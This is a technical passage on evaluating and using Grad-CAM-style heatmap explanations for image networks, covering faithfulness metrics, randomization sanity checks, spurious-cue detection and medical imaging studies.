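The averaging fault matters most when a user asks about one place in the picture. A segmentation network gives every pixel its own class scores, so a user can ask why it labelled a particular patch "car". Seg-Grad-CAM adds up the "car" scores within the patch, takes the gradient of that sum and averages it over each channel. If the picture has two cars, the channels that respond to cars are active on both, so the map for one car also marks the other.

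Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, point out that the top left of a picture is unlikely to affect the label of a patch at the bottom right, but Seg-Grad-CAM gives both places the same weight. Their method averages the gradients over small windows instead of the whole grid, enlarges the result to the grid's original size and multiplies it by the activations cell by cell:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{Up}\left[ \mathrm{Pool}\left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \right) \right] \odot A^k \right).$$

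For segmentation, $y^c$ is the summed score of the chosen patch. A window of one cell gives HiResCAM, and a window as large as the grid gives Grad-CAM. In the four-cell example, a window one row high and two columns wide gives mean gradients of 2 and −2 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. The map is 4 and 0 in the top row and zeros below. This removes the false peak at the bottom left, but the top-right cell is still missing because the window averages its gradient of 2 with the −6 beside it.

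Hasany and colleagues compared the methods on sample photographs and CT scans, using RISE as a reference. RISE covers the picture with thousands of random masks and records how well the model still segments the chosen region under each one. It needs no gradients, so it does not have the averaging problem. Seg-Grad-CAM's maps depended little on the chosen region, while Seg-XRes-CAM's were more local and looked more like those from RISE. The comparison was visual and covered only a few pictures.

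In another test, the network segmented each picture again with only the highlighted part kept. When the gradients were averaged over small windows, the maps were sometimes too narrow for the network to recover the object. Taking the largest gradient in each window worked more reliably, but those maps also kept more of the picture, which makes the task easier. The user must choose the layer, window size and pooling method, and each choice changes the map.

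Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class, have the same problem. Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's channel weights but multiplies each channel by a "space map", the absolute values of its gradients divided by the largest of them. This sets the heatmap to zero at cells that cannot affect the chosen box. Yamauchi's *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* replaces the channel weights with those of Grad-CAM++.

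In the four-cell example, the space map is 1 at the top left for the first channel, and 1 and 0.33 in the top row for the second. The original version gives 2 at the top left and zero everywhere else, because the second channel's weight is still −1. With Grad-CAM++ weights, the top row becomes 0.31 and 0.20, in nearly the same proportion as the true 8 and 6. But the space map ignores signs, so a cell that lowered the score can still look like support if its channel has a positive weight.

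Yamauchi tested these methods on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with photographs from the COCO dataset. The table gives the share of maps whose highest point fell inside the object's labelled box, the share of the heat inside that box, and two scores that track the probability of the detected class as pixels are removed or restored in the order given by the map. D-RISE is a version of RISE for detectors, and ODAM is another gradient-based method that makes a separate map for each object.

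| Method | Peak in box (higher is better) | Heat in box (higher is better) | Removal (lower is better) | Restoration (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.389 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.650 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.649 | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.853 |
| D-RISE | 0.624 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.781 |
| ODAM | 0.916 | 0.737 | 0.113 | 0.745 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 0.911 | 0.726 | 0.071 | 0.916 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ | 0.981 | 0.743 | 0.055 | 0.942 |

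Grad-CAM's highest point missed the object in 61% of cases, and only 13% of its heat fell inside the box. The space map did much better on both measures, but part of that gain comes from how the detector works. Faster R-CNN scores each box from the features inside it, so the gradients concentrate there, and any method that weights cells by their gradients will tend to put its heat inside the box.

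The removal and restoration tests, which do not depend on the labelled boxes, also favour the space map. For the other methods, the test results agree less well with the first two columns. Grad-CAM++ put only 15% of its heat inside the box, against 74% for ODAM, but scored better than ODAM on both tests.

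## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

Grad-CAM++ put far less of its heat inside the object's box than ODAM did, yet it scored better on the removal test. These results do not conflict, because heat inside the box measures localization and the removal test measures faithfulness. Draelos and Carin give the example of a model that recognizes a train by its tracks. A faithful map for "train" would mark the tracks, so a test based on the train's outline would give that map a low score.

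### Overlap with the object

Intersection over union, the usual measure of overlap, divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the object by the total area they cover together. If a map highlights 40 cells, the object covers 40 and they share 20, the score is 20/60, or about 33 on a 100-point scale.

Draelos and Carin calculated this score on PASCAL VOC 2012 for the two altered networks on which HiResCAM is exact. They gave each method its best threshold for each class and network, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the results. Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped the objects more than HiResCAM's did, scoring 31.8 against 29.1 on ResNet-34 and 29.4 against 28.9 on DenseNet-121. Anyone choosing by overlap would therefore pick Grad-CAM, although its heatmaps reflected the networks' computation less accurately.

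The overlap scores for single classes are no better as a guide to faithfulness. On ResNet-34, Grad-CAM was furthest from the network's computation for airplanes, but both methods had an overlap of 36.0 for that class. Grad-CAM was closest for sofas, where it had its largest lead in overlap, 36.3 to 28.3.

People's judgments have the same weakness, because people can see the object in an image but not what the network used. Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet-34, with five workers answering each question. For 18 of the 20 classes, workers chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the object more often than they chose the HiResCAM map. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%.

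Low overlap between a heatmap and the labelled region can also come from the model. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues made maps for a network that classifies brain tumours and divided the share of heat inside each tumour by the share of the picture the tumour covered. The median was 4.2 for meningiomas but only 1.7 for gliomas, although both types cover about the same number of feature-map cells. The researchers suggest that the network may use the swelling around gliomas, which lies outside the labelled outline. They did not test this, but if they are right, a faithful map of a glioma would score badly.

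Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful. Their proof covers feature-map cells in networks with one fully connected layer, so most heatmaps need other evidence. The common tests change either the image or the network and measure the effect.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers usually call the removal and restoration tests from earlier sections deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the image's pixels with those of an uninformative baseline, such as a black or blurred image, starting with the pixels that are brightest in the map. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test plots the class probability against the share of pixels changed, and the score is the area under that curve. A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

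In the four-cell example, suppose each cell corresponds to a quarter of the picture, and blacking out a quarter sets its cell's activations to zero. The top-left quarter contributes 8 of the score's 14 points, the top-right contributes 6 and the bottom two contribute nothing. HiResCAM ranks the top-left quarter first and the top-right second. Grad-CAM ranks the bottom-left first and the top-left second. If ties go to the upper cell, the remaining share of the score is as follows.

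| Order of removal | Nothing removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

Grad-CAM ranks a false peak first, so its first step is wasted. The insertion areas are 0.77 and 0.52, each 1 minus the corresponding deletion area because this score is linear.

In a real network, the deletion and insertion tests can give conflicting results. If either the beak or the wings are enough for the network to recognize a bird, the probability stays high during deletion until both are gone, but rises during insertion as soon as one returns. Both curves describe the network correctly, so it makes sense to report both.

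The two tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they cannot detect a map that exaggerates weak evidence. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by raising every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8. A cell at 1% of the peak then appears at 56%, and much more of the picture lights up. The order of the pixels stays the same, so any score based on that order does too.

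A more serious problem is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the network has lost its evidence or because it is reacting to the blacked-out regions. The choice of baseline can even reverse a ranking, as it did for Attention Rollout in the wafer audit.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes the holes less conspicuous by blending each removed region into its surroundings and adding noise. It removes pixels both most important first and least important first, and averages the difference in probability between the two orders. With the rankings from the example and removals of 25%, 50% and 75%, the average difference is 0.71 for HiResCAM and 0.05 for Grad-CAM. A blended picture is still not a natural one, but damage that is equally harmful in both orders cancels out.

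### How a nearly uniform map gets a good score

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily an uninformative map can score well on average drop. Its "Fake-CAM" map is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top-left corner. It contains no information about the network but leaves almost the whole picture visible. The table gives Fake-CAM's scores, in percent, on VGG-16 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The last column is a combined score explained below.

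| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |

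Fake-CAM has by far the best average drop and increase in confidence. Its increase in confidence is close to half, probably because hiding one corner slightly raises the probability about as often as it lowers it.

Deletion scores reveal that Fake-CAM is uninformative, but insertion scores on this network do not. Fake-CAM's insertion score of 35.70 is well above Grad-CAM's 19.56, even though nearly all its pixels are tied and the software has to order them arbitrarily. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored higher, 48.48 to 38.72. An insertion score is therefore of little use unless it is compared with the score of an uninformative map on the same network.

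Poppi and colleagues' replacement, ADCC, combines average drop with two other measures. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new map made from the masked picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the average brightness of the map. ADCC is the harmonic mean

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left( \frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}} \right)^{-1}.$$

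ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its terms is. One of those terms is 1 minus complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is only 0.01%.

Domeniconi and colleagues showed that a fixed map can score well on ADCC too. Their "HalfCAM" is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is perfect because the map never changes. If halving the brightness of the pictures causes an average drop of, say, 10%, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, HalfCAM's ADCC was comparable to those of real methods.

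Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which replaces average drop with the ROAD score in the same formula. HalfCAM gets a low ARCC because its pixels have no meaningful order. To test the measures, they trained networks to recognize six geometric shapes pasted onto crowded drawings from *Where's Waldo?*. The drawings gave no clue to the shape, so a good map should mark only the shape. Among the measures they tested, ARCC agreed best with the true outlines. On FunnyBirds, an independent set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average drop agreed least with the reference scores on both sets.

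This is good evidence against average drop but weaker evidence for ARCC over ROAD. The pasted shapes are often small, which favours a measure that rewards small maps. A network could also recognize a square from one corner, in which case a faithful map would not show the full outline. More fundamentally, coherency and complexity describe what people want from a map, but a faithful map has to be complex if the network uses the whole picture.

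Other replacements measure different changes in probability. *JAFAR* (2025) reports both average drop and average gain, which is how much masking raises the probability. Fake-CAM would score close to zero on average gain because it barely changes the picture. Cai masks the picture with the inverse of the map, leaving only the supposedly unimportant parts, and measures the drop in probability. A uniformly bright map would do very well on this measure because its inverse hides everything.

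### Replacing the weights or the labels

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that a map cannot explain what a network learned if the map stays the same after that learning is removed, and they propose two tests.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. This takes 17 stages in Inception v3, an ImageNet network. At each stage, the researchers compare the new map with the original. The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them. This network can memorize the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training pictures, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps match those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot depend on any real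 link between pictures and labels.

Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, as their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The failed maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The failures matter for the two crowd studies in the original Grad-CAM paper because both tested Guided Grad-CAM.

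The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the map's values. After several stages of randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Multiplying the picture by its gradient gave the same pattern of results. FullGrad's heatmap includes the absolute values of that product, so it may keep the outlines too, but Adebayo and colleagues' tests predate FullGrad.

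Grad-CAM also did not pass clearly on every similarity measure. On Inception v3, its maps stayed as close to their originals by the structural similarity index (SSIM) as the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's coarse, smooth maps share more structure with one another than speckled maps do.

Passing the test shows only that the heatmap changes with the network, not that it marks the right places. Grad-CAM's channel weights change when the network's weights do, but each one still applies equally to every position in its channel. Grad-CAM can therefore pass the test and still highlight the part of the image that the masked VGG-16 cannot use.

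### Criticism of the randomization test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an excellent score. One factor in SSIM compares two patches $A$ and $B$ by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and $C$ is 0.001, identical patches give 1 and unrelated patches give about 0.01. A program that draws a new random map each time would therefore appear highly sensitive to the network. Pixel gradients are noisy to begin with, so part of their good result may come from noise.

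Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomized, because the earlier layers remain intact. If those earlier layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, later layers cannot use it, and the patch should stay dark. In a ResNet, skip connections preserve even more. When they randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so the explanations should have stayed similar too.

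They then compared the randomization test with an occlusion test that replaced patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization test, clearly beat plain gradients on the occlusion test. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed the same pattern. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise follows from the formula and does not depend on LRP.

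The choice of pictures also affects the test's result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's heatmap may highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks in which only part of each picture determined the label. In one, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label always came from the first group. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso on the trained network but both objects on a random one, so it passed the test it had failed on ordinary pictures. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

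*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs. The first uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The second replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. These repairs address the problem with noise but don't test whether the map marks the right location.

### Ten maps on the same pictures

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on eight existing methods and two versions of their own, SVD-Fusion CAM, one using a single layer and the other combining two. They used EfficientNet networks, which have Swish activations, and measured deletion and insertion scores on 180 brain scans and 180 PASCAL VOC photographs. For the randomization test, they used 60 scans and five sets of random weights. The last column of the table shows the rank correlation, ignoring its sign, between the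 maps from before and after they randomized only the classifier at the end of the network. A lower value means that the map changed more.

| Method | Scans, deletion (lower is better) | Scans, insertion (higher is better) | Photographs, deletion (lower is better) | Photographs, insertion (higher is better) | Correlation after randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 | 0.265 |
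| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 | 0.307 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 | 0.280 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.361 | 0.837 | 0.330 |
| LayerCAM | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.371 | 0.813 | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.515 | 0.766 | 0.372 | 0.821 | 0.683 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.549 | 0.695 | 0.551 | 0.674 | 0.487 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.556 | 0.706 | 0.573 | 0.640 | 1.000 |

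The table leaves out SVD-Grad-CAM and PCG-CAM, which look for a main pattern as Eigen-CAM does, but in the gradients. SVD-Grad-CAM scored almost the same as Grad-CAM. PCG-CAM had the lowest correlation of all, 0.244, but worse deletion and insertion scores than Grad-CAM.

HiResCAM did best on three of the four deletion and insertion measures. SVD-Fusion CAM led only on insertion for the scans, and that lead disappears after correction for multiple comparisons. Because the researchers were proposing a rival method, their results are fairly strong evidence for HiResCAM, but its lead over Grad-CAM is only about 0.02 on each measure.

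The two-layer version of SVD-Fusion CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on the deletion test for the scans. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues blame the test, arguing that removing scattered pixels from a scan produces pictures far from the training data. They may be right, but insertion also gives the network unnatural pictures, and they give more weight to the insertion result, which favours their method.

XGrad-CAM's poor scores are probably a weak guide to how it performs on ReLU networks. It divides by the sum of a channel's activations, which can be close to zero when Swish makes some of them negative. Grad-CAM++ has a similar weakness, and it scored lower than Grad-CAM on all four measures here. LayerCAM was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied it only to the deepest layer, although it was designed for earlier layers too.

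The methods differ more in the randomization results. Eigen-CAM's correlation of 1.000 follows from its formula, which uses only the activations at the chosen layer. Randomizing the classifier cannot change those activations because the classifier comes after that layer. LayerCAM uses gradients, but its maps still had a correlation of 0.920 with the originals when the network could no longer classify anything.

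This is probably because LayerCAM discards negative gradients, so an active channel can only brighten the map. The random positive weights average out when summed over hundreds of channels, and the map mostly shows where the layer is active. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, which would explain its 0.683.

LayerCAM also had the best pointing-game score of the eight existing methods on the scans. Its highest point fell inside the tumour in 30.7% of cases, against 19.9% for Grad-CAM. A map can therefore locate tumours relatively well while depending very little on what the classifier learned about them. Grad-CAM's maps do depend on the classifier, but they put heat in the blind strip of the masked VGG-16, which LayerCAM would leave dark.

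The lower correlations do not support a finer ranking, as the researchers also conclude. Even unrelated maps have an average absolute correlation above zero. It is about 0.10 for 64 independent cells, the size of the grid used for the scans, and higher for smooth maps because neighbouring cells resemble each other. The values of 0.244 to 0.331 may therefore be close to what unrelated maps would produce. When the researchers randomized deeper into the network, all the methods except LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM ended up between 0.26 and 0.36, with differences smaller than the variation between random draws. The comparison does not include FullGrad.

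### Checks to run, in order

The following checks go roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A map that fails an early one usually does not need the later ones.

1. Look at the values before the final ReLU and rescaling, and compare the maps of several unrelated pictures. This can rule out a blank map stretched into colour and a blob that appears in the same place every time.
2. Make a map for a second class in the same picture. If the two maps differ, the method is not just marking every object or edge.
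3. Calculate HiResCAM from the same activations and gradients. If it matches the Grad-CAM map, averaging did not create the pattern at that layer. If it does not, the HiResCAM map is the better guide to which cells contributed.
4. Randomize the classifier several times and compare the maps, keeping their signs. For reference, calculate the correlation between maps of unrelated pictures. This can rule out a map that depends only on the picture and the earlier layers.
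5. Run deletion and insertion with at least two baselines, such as black and blurred. Include a random order, a map that always marks the centre and an edge detector as controls. This can rule out a ranking that is no better than one made without the network.
6. Change the specific region that the explanation depends on, for example by painting over the tracks, and then change a region of the same size elsewhere. If only the first change lowers the score for "train", the effect does not come from editing the picture as such. If neither does, the claim that the network needed the tracks is probably wrong.
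7. Train the same kind of network on pictures in which only one known feature predicts the label, and confirm that changing this feature changes the output. If the map misses the feature, the method is unsuitable for finding evidence of that kind. Remove-and-retrain is about as expensive, but it tests how much information the marked pixels contain, which a new network may use differently from the original.

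## Using heatmaps to find model errors and spurious cues

A heatmap can pass every check in the previous section and still not help anyone find a fault in the model. To find one, someone has to notice that the bright region is odd, work out which feature there misled the model, and confirm that it did. Many faults involve a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training pictures but has no real connection with it. For example, if most X-rays from one hospital show a disease, a network may learn to use that hospital's printed tag instead of the patient's lungs.

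### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a gender bias in a classifier, which they then repaired. They had trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on validation pictures from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the pictures of doctors showed men, and 93% of the pictures of nurses showed women.

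A rule that used gender alone would get about 85% of those pictures right, the average of 78% and 93%. If each class had equal numbers of men and women, the same rule would get only half right. Validation pictures with the same skew therefore could not expose the problem.

Selvaraju and colleagues added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same and retrained the network. It then scored 90% on what they call "a more balanced test set". The new maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. For one picture, both networks correctly answered "nurse", but the original network's map marked the face and the retrained network's map marked the short sleeves. Accuracy on that picture could not have shown this difference, which is a good reason to look at maps as well as scores.

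The experiment does not show how much the heatmaps helped. The new training pictures raised the accuracy, and nobody searched for the fault without heatmaps for comparison. Sorting the errors by gender or counting the men and women in 500 pictures would have pointed to the same cause. It is also unclear whether the 82% and 90% accuracies were measured on the same test pictures, so part of the eight-point rise could reflect an easier test.

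The maps also highlighted the face, but people had to infer that the model was relying on gender. That inference is easy when the cue fits a familiar stereotype, but much harder when nobody suspects the cue.

### When nobody has named the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some trained to rely on a planted cue, by rating how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other.

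Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad heatmaps average the pixel gradients over noisy copies of a picture. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

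| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had no warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. Adebayo and colleagues report this effect as statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly a rejection. The median fell below 3 only among participants who had a warning and used TCAV, which requires the user to name the cue first. The ratings are also noisy. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, so a one-point difference is weak evidence either way.

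The study did not include Grad-CAM, whose smooth blobs might be easier to read than SmoothGrad's specks, or might hide a small cue altogether.

Adebayo and colleagues also measured the maps directly, using classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class, then used structural similarity to compare each map with an ideal map that marked only the planted cue. Pixel-gradient maps scored 0.71 for dog classifiers that relied on the tag, and 0.76 for tagged pictures given to dog classifiers that ignored it. Heat on the tag was therefore not evidence that a classifier used it. For hand X-rays, the maps did score higher when the classifier relied on the tag, but the difference was small (0.65 against 0.56).

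The blurred background was harder to detect. Pixel-gradient maps from hand X-ray classifiers that relied on it scored only 0.21. All these comparisons used images that contained the cue. Someone who inspects only untagged X-rays cannot see a tag highlighted, even if the network relies heavily on tags.

To check whether a classifier relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures it had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class linked with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. This test is better than a heatmap for checking a suspected cue. Heatmaps are more useful for suggesting which cues to test.

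*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for how well different kinds of explanation detect cues that nobody has named in advance, and concludes that some may be effective. But a person looking at heatmaps may still miss a difference that a score can detect.

Other studies of people are not encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues (2021), whose work Adebayo and colleagues discuss, found heatmaps no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures. In a randomized study of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model, according to Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

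### Heatmaps and radiologists

Chest X-rays allow a more demanding comparison, because radiologists can mark where a disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, with radiologists on ten findings. One group of radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and a separate group outlined it again as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and the highest point of its heatmap fell inside the finding 29.4% less often than the point they chose.

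The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. Grad-CAM generally did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings. But on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher. Saporta and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid may explain the poor results. A 14×14 map stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide has cells about 143 pixels across.

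A network can also classify X-rays well while its heatmaps locate the findings poorly. For support devices such as tubes and wires, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.969, meaning that a randomly chosen X-ray with a device scored higher than a randomly chosen one without a device about 97% of the time. Yet the heatmap's highest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues stress that such a result does not show whether the map or the model is at fault. The map may be a useful warning that the model is using something other than the device, or it may be wrong and could lead someone to reject a good model. Grad-CAM's averaging step cannot be the cause at the last layer of an ordinary DenseNet-121, so the remaining possible causes are the coarse grid and the model itself.

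### Errors at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can help hospitals identify a classifier's wrong predictions. They trained a DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions, each about one finding in one X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the "yes" decisions were wrong.

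The researchers scored each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the heat inside the chest region divided by the share of the picture that the region covers. If the region covers 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. They calculated this score for Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on partly masked copies of the picture.

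They compared enrichment with two measures of the network's confidence. The first, the margin, is the distance between the network's score and the threshold for a positive prediction. The second is how closely the predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agree.

The table shows how well each measure separated correct from wrong "yes" decisions by the DenseNet-121, using Grad-CAM maps. The middle columns give AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to a score that combined both confidence measures.

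| Hospital | "Yes" decisions that were wrong | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 63.6% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47.1% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 56.6% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, but better than enrichment did at every site. For the transformer, enrichment alone had an AUROC between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to confidence changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

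In Hanoi, enrichment was informative on its own but made the combined score worse. The researchers had fitted that score at NIH, where decisions with more chest-centred maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence. High enrichment therefore counted against a decision in the combined score, but in Hanoi it was associated with correct decisions. Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, though the relation at NIH was close to zero. They attribute much of the change to the mix of findings. Within single findings, the median AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

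In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the "yes" decisions with the largest margins lowered the share of errors from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%.

Enrichment helped in one exploratory analysis, in which the researchers refitted the combined score with labels from each hospital. It improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer, but still did not improve the detection of wrong "yes" decisions. A hospital with labelled X-rays would also need them more urgently to reset the model's thresholds. With the NIH thresholds, the DenseNet-121 caught 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford.

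The result for wrong "yes" decisions makes sense for the DenseNet-121, because its Grad-CAM map is the positive part of its class activation map. A confident false positive requires strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong decisions.

This is strong evidence against using enrichment as an alarm, but weaker evidence against radiologists using heatmaps, because a radiologist can often tell heat on a tumour from heat on a healthy rib and enrichment cannot. However, on 520 findings at Stanford, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the finding in 57.5% of cases for the DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. A radiologist who dismissed every finding with a misplaced peak would dismiss many real ones.

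Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps, and such tests are rare. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review, found no such tests in the 14 studies it covered. Five of the 14 judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

### The wrong organ in CT scans

A misleading heatmap could lead someone to reject a sound model. Draelos and Carin made Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for AxialNet, a network that detects many abnormalities in a chest CT scan at once. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. Both maps were for the same network, scan and finding, so only the explanation method differed.

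*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) names groundglass (a hazy patch in the lung), opacity and aspiration as findings with this problem. It suggests this happens because these findings look light grey on a scan and activate channels that respond to light grey. The heart is a brighter light grey than the nearby lung tissue, so it activates those channels more strongly. Because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the heart is then brightest in the map, even if the gradients there are small.

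An auditor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might conclude that the network had learned a spurious link between the heart and lung disease, and retrain the network to fix a fault it didn't have. The two methods gave similar maps for other findings, including honeycombing, a pattern of scarring in the lung. These examples show that the error occurs in medical images, but not how often.

### What to record with a heatmap

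Readers can challenge a heatmap only if whoever made it records enough for them to reproduce it. Reproduction also matters because someone can alter a heatmap while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same. The table lists what to record.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, trained weights, training data, input size and software versions | A different network, or the same one in different software, can give different outputs |
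| Score | Class, logit or probability, any contrasting class, and the value itself | Maps for the logit and the probability can mark different regions |
| Layer | The exact output used and its grid size; for a transformer, also the extraction point and treatment of the class token | A neighbouring output can give a different or blank map |
| Formula | The equation, including how it treats negative gradients and negative map values | Libraries use the name "Grad-CAM++" for different calculations |
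| Normalization | Smallest and largest values before rescaling, the rescaling rule, the enlargement method and any threshold | Rescaling can make a nearly uniform map look vivid |
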